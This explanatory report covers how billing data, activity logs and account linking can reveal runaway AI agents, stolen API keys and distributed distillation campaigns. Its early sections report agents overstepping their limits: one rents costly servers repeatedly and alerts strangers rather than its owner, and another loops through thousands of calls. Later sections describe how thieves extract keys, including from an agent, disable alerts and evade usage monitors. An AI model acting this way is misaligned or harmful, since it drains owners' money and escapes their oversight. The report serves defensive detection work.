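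InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. People on the network thought a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The owner said the agent then deployed the same template repeatedly, adding another copy of everything each time. The owner shut it down after about a day and was billed $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

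The first warning went to strangers, the network's volunteers. While the agent waited for approval, it told them that its servers were already running and using up credits by the hour. The volunteers didn't control the AWS account, and some of them tried to trap the agent in endless junk text. The owner acted only after several charges had reached the card.

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the amounts are based on the owner's statements and that nobody knows whether the owner had set up any alert. The case therefore shows what happens without a working control, but not that AWS's alerts failed. It also shows that the bill was a slow way to detect the problem, since AWS's CloudTrail log can record the creation of a server within minutes, as InfoQ notes.

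An agent reconciling accounts at a financial-services company got stuck in a much faster loop. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, and reached the trade press through Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) reports that the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, disrupted live business transactions and ran up a bill of about $50,000, or more than $800 a minute. A billing tool as slow as AWS's would most likely have shown nothing until the loop had ended.

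Posts about runaway agents often repeat a figure of $47,000, which has little evidence behind it. In the story, set in November 2025, four agents were doing market research when two of them, an analyser and a verifier, sent work back and forth for 264 hours. PolicyLayer retells the story but found no named company or conventional post-mortem, only several first-person posts that seem to share one author. It still thinks the amount looks genuine. However, the story gives weekly spending of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 before the final $47,000, yet 264 hours is only 11 days. The story is safer to use as an illustration than as evidence.

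In this illustration, nobody was checking the spending. It rose sevenfold in the second week, when the total was still only about $1,000.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and got a $14,000 bill for one day's use of Claude models on Bedrock. Thieves caused that bill, but an agent stuck in a loop could run up the same charges. AWS (2026) announced on 19 August that its Cost Anomaly Detection tool now covers Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock. This closes the gap described earlier, but AWS announced no change to the tool's delay.

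### Do AWS's thresholds work?

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations above normal and a critical alert at three. It also suggests separate alarms when a session uses five times the average number of tokens, when tool calls come at three times their usual rate, and when a job involving several agents costs twice its historical average. AWS advises customers to first collect two to four weeks of data. It calls the multiples reasonable starting points and gives no false-alarm rates for them.

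The fivefold alarm does well on the worked example. If a normal session takes 50 turns, a loop reaches five times the normal token count at turn 118, because tokens grow much faster than turns. With caching, the agent has spent only about $2 by then. But the customer has to count tokens per session as they come in, either in its own logs or with a monitoring product.

Token use varies widely even among ordinary runs, which could make a spending alarm useless. Bai and colleagues gave 500 software problems to agents built on eight models and had each agent attempt every problem four times. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem.

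Repeated runs of one task would probably not set off the fivefold alarm often. The thirtyfold difference is an extreme, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. Both figures compare a run with the cheapest one, while AWS's threshold compares it with the average. A run that uses 30 times as much as the cheapest exceeds five times the average only if the average is less than six times the cheapest.

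Differences between tasks are a bigger problem. In the study, the task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest, and human judgements of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. An agent that handles a mixture of tasks will sometimes far exceed its average token use while doing its job. AWS's twofold threshold for jobs with several agents leaves the least room for this variation.

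Alarms based on standard deviations have the opposite weakness, because one expensive run in the baseline can raise the threshold enough to miss a loop. Suppose 99 runs cost $1 each and one legitimate run costs $30. The average is $1.29 and the standard deviation is about $2.90, so the critical alert goes off at roughly $10. A loop that costs nine times as much as a normal run would not trigger it, even though that is more than five times the average.

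A cost forecast for each task would help, because the alarm could compare each run against it. Bai and colleagues asked the agents to predict their token use before starting. The predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were consistently too low, so budgets based on them would stop many legitimate runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that clearer task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

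### Telling a loop from hard work

An agent that has used ten times its normal tokens may be stuck or may be working on a hard problem. The individual steps often show which, even though the total doesn't. PolicyLayer recommends looking for repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments, cycles through a small set of calls, and more exchanges between two agents than any human task would plausibly need.

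When Bai and colleagues compared coding runs of the same problem, the more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files far more often, with little or no gain in accuracy. The models also tended to use more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

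Repetition alone doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Even on problems that every model solved, around half of the file actions by the more expensive models were repeats. Programmers also reopen the same file many times in an afternoon. And an agent waiting for a long job to finish may correctly check its status every minute and get the same answer for an hour.

A better test is whether the agent keeps repeating the same action and getting the same result. One rule in TokenOps, Microsoft's cost-control system, checks for this. It first adds a correction to the agent's instructions, then stops the run if that doesn't help. An agent that rewords its search slightly each time could escape an exact comparison, so a monitor should also check whether anything outside the conversation has changed. For a coding agent that might be the number of tests that pass, and for an accounting agent the number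 of records still unreconciled. If a coding agent's files and test results haven't changed in 50 turns, it is probably stuck, whatever it has cost.

Most of this evidence is only in the agent's own logs, but token counts for each call can partly substitute for it. An agent in a tight loop should add nearly the same amount of text at every turn and produce replies of nearly the same length, while real work is more uneven. Hourly totals would hide this pattern.

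### Alerts and hard limits

A hard limit refuses further calls, but an alert helps only if someone receives it. On 16 July 2026, a fault at AWS began showing customers incorrect cost estimates, some in the trillions of dollars. AWS's alarm detected the anomaly within eight minutes, according to a status notice quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. But the alarm neither stopped the faulty process nor alerted the engineers, who found out from customers more than four and a half hours later.

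A monthly spending limit is the easiest to set up, but a loop early in the month can use up the whole budget and leave nothing for legitimate work until the next month. A limit on each API key confines the damage to the programs that share that key. A limit on each run works best against loops because it can be much lower. If a normal run costs $2, a $20 limit leaves plenty of room for hard tasks.

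The table gives rough savings for the three large cases, assuming that spending was steady, that someone acted on an alert immediately, and that the limits covered the charges.

| Case | Alert from billing data 8–12 hours old | $1,000 monthly cap | $100 limit per run, checked before each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, $50,000 in under an hour | Nothing | About $40,000, if the cap takes ten minutes to act | Almost everything |
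| DN42, $6,531 in about a day | Half to two-thirds | At most about half, since AWS's budget actions use the same delayed data | Almost everything, but only if the limit covers cloud services |
| Market-research agents, $47,000 (unverified) | Almost everything | About $46,000 | Almost everything |

The condition in the DN42 row matters because tools that limit spending on models usually count calls to a model provider, as Kelly notes, and most of that bill came from servers. AWS lets customers block an account from launching large machines. That rule doesn't depend on cost data, so it takes effect immediately.

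A spending limit on a run can also fail when several agents share it. When Microsoft tested TokenOps with two agents sharing a $2 budget, each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this with one shared record of spending. Before each call, the system also calculates the most the call could cost and refuses it if that would exceed the budget. This check matters when an agent starts many sub-agents, because dozens of calls may be under way before the cost of any of them is recorded.

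In 27 trials, the system reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The system's developers ran this small test, and they measured cost and completion but not whether the answers were right.

A prepaid balance doesn't cap an agent's spending if it refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, the head of the billing company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). Jenkins had given the agent a prepaid balance, which would normally stop it when the money ran out, but he had set the balance to refill with another $1,000 each time (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*).

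Hard limits cause problems of their own. A cap on a shared key stops every program that uses the key, including those that serve customers. Stopping a run in the middle can leave a job half done, for example with the old records deleted and the new ones not yet written. The tokens already used are usually wasted too, unless the software saved its progress. Microsoft's TokenOps therefore tries less disruptive measures first. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches to a less expensive model and instructs the agent to answer with what it has. For a task without side effects, even a full stop may do little harm. In the coding experiments, the most expensive attempts at a problem were hardly more accurate than cheaper ones, so starting again is often reasonable.

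Automatic limits also depend on correct data. During the AWS fault in July, customers may have received false budget and anomaly alerts, and some of the inflated estimates were believable. Some customers stopped or even deleted working services, according to *AWS’s Billing Bug*, a post by the backup software company N2WS. An automatic cut-off tied to those estimates could have done the same while the owners slept. A limit based on the token counts returned with each model response wouldn't have been triggered, because it doesn't use billing data.

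## Can they reveal stolen API keys?

A thief can use a stolen API key to run up a bill as quickly as a looping agent can. Unlike the agent, the thief can also choose how fast to spend, spread the spending over many victims and sometimes turn off alerts. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in 2024 (LLM stands for large language model). Others call it token jacking.

Billing records reveal a stolen key most clearly when the customer is small. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026 someone got hold of their Google Cloud key and ran up $82,000 in two days, mostly on Google's Gemini models. That is about 455 times their usual monthly bill, so even a crude alarm would detect it. But the thief spent an average of about $1,700 an hour,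 so an alarm in the first hour could have prevented much more of the loss than one on the second day.

### How thieves get keys and resell them

Resellers most often get keys that customers have accidentally left in public, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Keys turn up in published code, websites, chatbots and phone apps. One thief downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys. Other thieves hide malicious code in software that developers install. In March 2026, such an attack on LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models, affected more than 2,500 organisations and exposed credentials and keys, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

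Before using or selling a key, a thief checks what it can do. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes attackers who ran a script to see whether a stolen AWS key worked, then looked around the account in a web browser. Their first calls only listed the available services and permissions, which adds little or nothing to a bill.

Many stolen keys end up in a proxy network, which resells access to models. A customer of the network sends a request to its server, using a password that the reseller issued. The server swaps in a stolen key, forwards the request to the model provider and passes back the answer. It also rotates through its keys, so losing one doesn't stop the service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in August 2026 that many of these networks, also known as transfer stations, run on the same few open-source programs. The programs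 also handle the reseller's billing, so resellers keep usage records too.

Many of the buyers are developers who want cheaper access. Others live where the provider doesn't sell access, or want to collect a model's answers to train another model. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes someone at a Russian university who used stolen AWS credentials to get Claude's help with a student project on building a chatbot.

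The reseller avoids what would otherwise be its largest cost because the key's owner pays for the usage. One network offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while shifting almost $1 million in charges to a single company. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) takes this case from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report on thefts that Mandiant investigated. To cover those charges itself, the network would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each.

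Attackers can also use free accounts, which leave no victim with a surprising bill. But providers limit these accounts tightly. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists one company that allows 30 requests a minute and another that allows 1,000 a month on a trial key.

Some resellers don't need keys. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that mainly looked for models that companies ran on their own servers without requiring a password. Automated scanners searched the internet for such servers. Two to eight hours after a server appeared in a scan, computers linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested it. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. A company running its own model has no token bill to check, so it would have to notice that its processors were unusually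 busy.

Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security discovered the campaign through decoy servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. A decoy largely avoids the base-rate problem because it has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to use it is suspicious. A company could do something similar by creating an API key that none of its programs use, setting its spending limit close to zero, and leaving it where a thief would find it.

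### Signs that come before the bill

In mid-2024 Sysdig monitored attackers who were using stolen AWS credentials to call models on Bedrock. They usually made a few hundred requests a day, but on 11 July they made 61,000 in three hours. An alarm on request volume would easily have caught that spike. Sysdig also found signs that can appear before a thief has run up any charges.

Some attackers listed the models available to an account, then asked AWS to turn on others that the owner hadn't enabled. Some requests failed because the attackers had left a required form empty. Attackers also deleted the setting that made AWS store prompts and answers. AWS's CloudTrail log recorded these changes and kept recording model calls after the deletion, though without their text.

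| Sign | When it appears | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that list services and permissions | Before any spending | A security check or a new employee |
| A program's credentials turning up in a web browser | Before any spending | A developer fixing a fault |
| Failed calls, for example with made-up keys or empty forms | Before any spending | A mistake in a program |
| A model that the account has never used | Before or at the first paid call | A new project or a newly released model |
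| A higher quota, a removed spending limit or disabled logging | Usually before heavy spending | A large job, or an attempt to save on storage |
| A new region or network address | At the first call | A move to new servers |
| Activity at night and on weekends | Within days | An agent or a scheduled job |
| A much higher total | Hours to weeks later | Growth |

Most early signs of a stolen API key appear in a cloud platform's activity log, not in its billing data. A model provider's usage report usually shows only a new model, activity at an odd hour or a higher total.

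Several signs together are much more informative than any one alone. Someone who tries a new model for an honest reason probably hasn't also used an address new to the company to switch off logging.

In several of the thefts Google describes, the victim had never activated the AI services that the thief used. These should be the easiest thefts to catch, because normal use is zero and no statistics are needed. Sugue reports that Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. But a company that doesn't use AI models has little reason to watch what it spends on them.

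A thief may also use a key while its owner is asleep, especially if he resells access around the world. Suppose a company uses a million tokens an hour for 50 office hours a week and none at other times. A thief who adds 5 percent to the weekly total, spread evenly over all 168 hours, uses about 15,000 tokens an hour. This raises usage during office hours by only 1.5 percent, which nobody will notice, but at 3 a.m. it is the only activity on the account. Night-time use reveals the theft only if the company's own agents don't run all night.

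Rules that look for particular calls can also go out of date quickly. Sysdig saw attackers using Converse, a new type of model call, within 30 days of AWS introducing it. CloudTrail recorded these calls under a different name, so a rule that searched only for the old name would have missed them.

### How much a late alarm costs

In 2024, Sysdig first estimated that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. It later raised the estimate to over $100,000 for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. Actual losses have since reached that level. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked access.

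Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim noticed and stopped them. Unit 42 points out that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use and total the bill only at the end of the billing cycle.

A thief who spends $100,000 a day typically runs up about $350 in charges before a call appears in CloudTrail, and $33,000 to $50,000 between updates of AWS's budget tool. In one of Google's cases, the thief made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second.

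A hard spending cap would have helped the Mexican developers far more than a better alarm. If they had set a $500 cap with a ten-minute delay, like Google's caps on Gemini, the theft would have cost them less than $800, assuming the thief spent at a steady rate.

An attacker stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server, and a software flaw had turned off the login page. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. METR had no spending limit, and it received no bill because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

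METR lists several reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens, and staff were used to errors about excessive use, many of them spurious. Not all users of its dashboard could see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a rate limit. Because METR wasn't paying, there was no natural ceiling on spending and no way to put a limit on the key.

Staff eventually discovered the theft when they realised that the increase in usage wasn't part of any evaluation. They could have noticed this in the first week if someone had been checking usage against the list of planned experiments. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and worked to remove uninformative ones.

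### How Microsoft discovered a proxy network

In the best-documented court case, the warning came from the content of the requests. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the people behind a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says they used stolen keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides them into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied the tools, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

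According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content, and learned only through a later investigation that the keys were stolen. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In these accounts, Microsoft discovered the abuse and traced it back to the victims, rather than the victims noticing it first on their bills.

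The network's proxy sent requests designed to resemble legitimate ones, according to a news report quoted in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025). This can get a thief past a check on a request's form, but it doesn't change what the thief is asking for.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how Azure monitors abuse. Classifiers look for harmful language and images in prompts and outputs, and another component looks for suspicious patterns of use. This component also depends on reading the content, because the patterns include how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.

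Content monitoring can miss stolen access, because many people who buy it want it for harmless work. The amended complaint adds three newly discovered users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who got into Microsoft's systems unlawfully but don't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. If all the network's customers had been like them, a classifier for harmful images would have found nothing, and usage records might have been the only warning.

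### Stolen keys used for further attacks

Resellers want to use as many tokens as they can, so they are easy to notice. Someone who steals a key to break into other computers may need far fewer tokens. Anthropic says such an intruder gains cover as well as free computing, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

Anthropic's report gives two examples. In the first, criminals thought to be affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took AI keys from several victims. They used one key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. In the second, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month in spring 2026, using only stolen keys. He got into at least 14 of his 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign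 platform, including people's political opinions.

The hacktivist had written a program that searched public software packages for keys, tested them and rotated his requests among those that worked. Anthropic says this let him blend his traffic with that of the keys' owners. With rotation, each owner sees only a fraction of the extra use, and losing one key hardly slows the attack.

Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed either operation, or whether any of the owners noticed. Even a bill sent promptly would have been slow compared with the attacks. In one intrusion linked to ShinyHunters, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An alarm after a day could still have shortened three weeks of attacks, but it couldn't have prevented that three-hour takeover.

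A model provider has a better chance than any of the victims of noticing that a thief is rotating through stolen keys, because it can see one network address using keys from several unrelated companies. Unit 42 lists 12 addresses from which thieves had recently made calls with stolen keys. However, an attacker can also change addresses, and some legitimate services send requests for many companies from a single address.

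### Thefts that the bill doesn't show

A proxy network can keep each theft small by spreading its use over many stolen keys, and small thefts are hardest to notice on large accounts. Suppose a network uses $1 million of tokens a month, spread evenly over 1,000 keys. Each owner's bill would rise by about $33 a day. The Mexican developers normally spent $6 a day, so their bill would rise to more than six times its usual level. A company that spends $50,000 a month would see an increase of 2 percent, which is well within the ordinary variation of most accounts.

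An intruder with enough access can also disable the warning. A stolen API key normally lets a thief call a model but not change the account's settings. A stolen developer account is more dangerous because, according to Unit 42, thieves use such accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits, and disable usage alerts and logging. An alert is much safer if it runs under a separate account that developers can't change, and if turning it off notifies someone else.

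One attacker in Google's report used a method called "burn and rotate", creating service accounts and deleting them soon afterward while watching the cloud provider's billing page to track the victim's costs. None of these accounts lasted long enough to have a useful baseline. An alarm on the company's total spending would still work, and so would one on the number of new service accounts. But the attacker could see the same costs as the victim, so he could have stayed below an obvious spending limit.

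Reconciliation can detect even a small theft because it doesn't rely on past usage. If a company sends all its requests through its own gateway, it can compare the gateway's token count for each key with the provider's. Suppose the gateway counted 40 million tokens last week and the provider counted 40.5 million. A rise of just over 1 percent wouldn't trigger an alarm based on past usage, but the extra 500,000 tokens must come from a thief, a counting error or a program that bypasses the gateway, all of which the company has reason to investigate.

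Unit 42 recommends such gateways and advises companies to make their keys work only from their own networks where they can. A stolen key then doesn't work from a transfer station, and if the provider reports the refused calls, the owner learns that someone has the key. But both measures fail if the thief breaks into the gateway, since the thief's calls then come from the right network and appear in both counts. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to look for flaws in this kind of routing software, and the attack on LiteLLM shows that some already do.

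## Can they reveal campaigns spread over thousands of accounts?

A company that wants to copy a rival's AI model can get access much as an ordinary customer does, but through thousands of accounts at once. If the company pays the bills on those accounts, nobody complains, so the provider has to notice for itself that the accounts are connected.

The copying method is distillation, or training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). It's a standard technique that AI companies use on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A distillation campaign is large-scale distillation of somebody else's model without permission.

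### Why a campaign needs so many answers

For each training question, the training program adjusts the student slightly to bring its answer closer to the teacher's. A single answer has little effect. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained a small model that could initially solve only 3.5 percent of a set of school maths problems. Its score rose by 7.5 points after 1,000 questions and answers, 10.4 points after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. A student that already had the skill needed far fewer examples, since it only had to learn the format of the answers. But a company that wants coding, data analysis and tool use has to collect answers for each.

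Some campaigns also use the teacher model to grade the student model during reinforcement learning. The student makes many attempts at a task and the teacher grades each one, so the number of calls grows quickly.

The most valuable material is the teacher model's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries, according to the journalist 许 (2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*).

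### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want it go through proxy networks, the resellers described earlier. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three of these companies of making more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

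In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September threat report gave a much larger figure for Alibaba and new figures for four other companies. The last column below comes from dividing the figures.

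| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million a day | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 for almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure | |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days | 280 to 1,100 |
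| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

Zhipu's figure is a range because it is unclear whether its 273 accounts were used for only the 770,609 exchanges Anthropic counted in one reasoning-extraction program or for all 3 million it attributed to the company over the same ten days.

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover different periods, and Anthropic may have attributed more of the older traffic to Alibaba by September. The number of accounts matters as much as the number of exchanges. If Alibaba's 25,000 accounts took about two months to make 29 million exchanges, each account averaged only about 20 a day.

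### Why a limit on each account fails

Six requests a day per account is fewer than many people send a chatbot in a morning, so no provider could set a limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts without losing most of its customers.

A developer can reach even Alibaba's 860 exchanges a day per account in a morning, because a single run of a coding agent can take hundreds of calls. A limit would mostly have made the campaign buy more accounts. With a daily cap of 500 exchanges per account, it would have needed 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to make 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba had two pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

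These averages assume that every account did an equal share of the work. If a tenth of Alibaba's accounts had carried 90 percent of the traffic, each of those 350 would have averaged about 7,700 exchanges a day, and a limit might have caught them. Exchanges also vary greatly in length, so token counts might have stood out more than request counts did.

A more useful check compares an account's usage with what it pays for. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three US security agencies, describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. It recommends watching the ratio of usage to subscription and looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. Both signs are in the billing records. But they would miss a relay like Moonshot's, and they could also flag the many honest developers who use everything they pay for.

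### How investigators link accounts

Investigators can instead use link analysis, the telecom method described earlier, which can lead them from one exposed account to thousands. They draw a graph with a line between any two accounts that share something. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a network address with C, all three end up in one group, even though A and C share nothing directly.

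One bad link can also pull in thousands of innocent customers, for example if the shared address belongs to a popular privacy service. Rarer links therefore deserve more weight. Suppose two unrelated accounts have one chance in 1,000 of matching on timing and, independently, one in 1,000 of matching on network, so that one pair in a million matches on both by chance. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, which would produce about 500,000 false matches. An investigator who starts from one known fraudulent account has only about a million pairs to check and should expect about one false match.

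Linking accounts is therefore much better at extending a known case than at finding a new one. A case can start with a stolen card, an alarm from a content classifier or a tip from another company.

In the February cases, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. It interpreted this as "load balancing", or spreading work over many accounts to get more done and attract less attention. It traced the accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the information attached to a request other than its text. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

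MiniMax's campaign was revealed partly by how it responded when Anthropic released a new model midway through: it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Every usage record includes the model's name, so a provider can see such a shift without reading any messages. The shift is weak evidence against any one account, because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. It is stronger evidence when thousands of accounts already linked by shared cards or addresses switch together.

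Campaigns try to remove these links. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. The US agencies say some intermediaries automatically obscure information about the user, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* lists automatic removal of metadata among the tactics in the advisory. Proxy networks also mix traffic from different customers. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic hidden among unrelated requests. Linking all of those accounts would expose the reseller but wouldn't show which of its customers was copying the model.

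### What timing alone can show

Even if a campaign's accounts share no cards or addresses, some program still has to decide which account sends the next request, and its choices can leave a pattern in when requests start and answers finish. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a provider could link accounts from those two times alone.

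Eight copies of a program might share 40 accounts, with each copy sending a request, waiting for the answer and then sending the next from a different account. Each account would be busy about a fifth of the time, but the number busy at once would stay close to eight, because whenever one fell idle another would soon start. Forty unrelated customers who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight busy at once, but the number would usually be two or three higher or lower.

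Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of each account's own variance)

An account that is busy a fifth of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to unrelated customers, the total number busy at once also has a variance of 6.4, so R, the ratio of the total's variance to that sum, is 1. If the eight copies never paused, the total would always be eight, so its variance and R would both be zero. R is therefore below 1 when accounts take turns, and it is above 1 when they are busy at the same time. The study uses other statistics to detect other patterns, such as accounts that always follow one another in a fixed order.

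Khilar hid a campaign's accounts among up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service's logs, then used timing to find them, starting from a fifth of the campaign's accounts. For several common ways of sharing work, within 20 minutes the method scored a random campaign account above a random unrelated one in 92 to 100 percent of cases. It also found two groups in the logs that nobody had planted, of 46 and 56 accounts with almost identical numbers of requests, which looked like relays.

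Searching without a lead was much harder, and on the same commercial logs it failed to find the rotating groups that Khilar had planted. Some ways of organising a campaign leave no trace in the timing, although they can slow the attacker by up to 45 percent when the provider's quotas are tight. A legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over several keys produces the same pattern as a campaign. Timing shows that accounts share machinery, but investigators need other evidence to learn why.

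Only the provider could run this test, because customers' usage reports don't give the exact time of each request.

### What the questions can show

Academic work on detecting model copying began by analysing the queries sent to the model. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and Marchal (2018) proposed measuring the distances between successive requests from each account and raising an alarm when their distribution departs from normal use. The distances should roughly follow a bell curve for an honest customer, but not for an attacker sending artificially generated requests. The researchers reported that the method detected every earlier attack without a false alarm.

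That result depended on the kind of attack. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA works well when an attacker mixes real images with artificial ones derived from them, but how to protect against newer methods of copying remains unsolved. Language models added another difficulty. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that PRADA and a similar method, SEAT, assume that a single account contains the whole attack. A campaign that sends six requests a day from each of 5,380 accounts violates that assumption.

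Khilar's study of queries looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual in the same way. Khilar inserted 50 colluding accounts, each sending about 33 questions a week, into data from real chatbot conversations. Checks on single accounts caught the campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks. The best group methods were then run without further changes on 17 later weeks. They caught campaigns that used questions from a maths dataset in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent.

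The test was easier than a real provider's job, because the colluders made up between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts. Khilar found no detector that worked acceptably when colluders made up 2.5 percent or less. If a provider had a million accounts, Moonshot's 5,380 would be about half a percent of them.

The method also flags honest customers. When small groups of accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, as a company comparing products might do, one of the detectors went off in about 80 percent or more of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar concludes that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week.

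In the experiment, campaigns whose questions looked ordinary enough to escape every detector gave the student model at most 42 percent of the gain from an easily detectable campaign. The experiment covered only one small student and one maths benchmark, but the result has a plausible explanation, since an attacker has trouble writing large numbers of requests that are both useful for training and typical of real users.

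Companies with their own customers can avoid that problem by forwarding their customers' requests. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. Each request came from a real person or program with a real task. Khilar argues that if a relay's traffic has the same statistical pattern as that of the users it relays, no monitor can tell the two apart from the questions alone. The provider would then have to rely mainly on links between accounts to detect the relay.

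Some copying involves no suspicious accounts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. The usage records for those conversations show only the original customers, not SenseTime.

### What the records contributed, and how quickly

According to its September report, Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It separately uses classifiers, which have to read the text, to detect attempts to extract a model's abilities.

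In the published cases, too, payment, timing and network information showed that accounts were working together, and request metadata helped identify who ran them. The prompts showed the purpose. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and every request from Alibaba's program included a fixed instruction that made Claude do something similar. Variations of one prompt also arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A provider might notice such a template in the usage records because the requests would have similar input lengths, but many ordinary business programs also send the same instructions all day.

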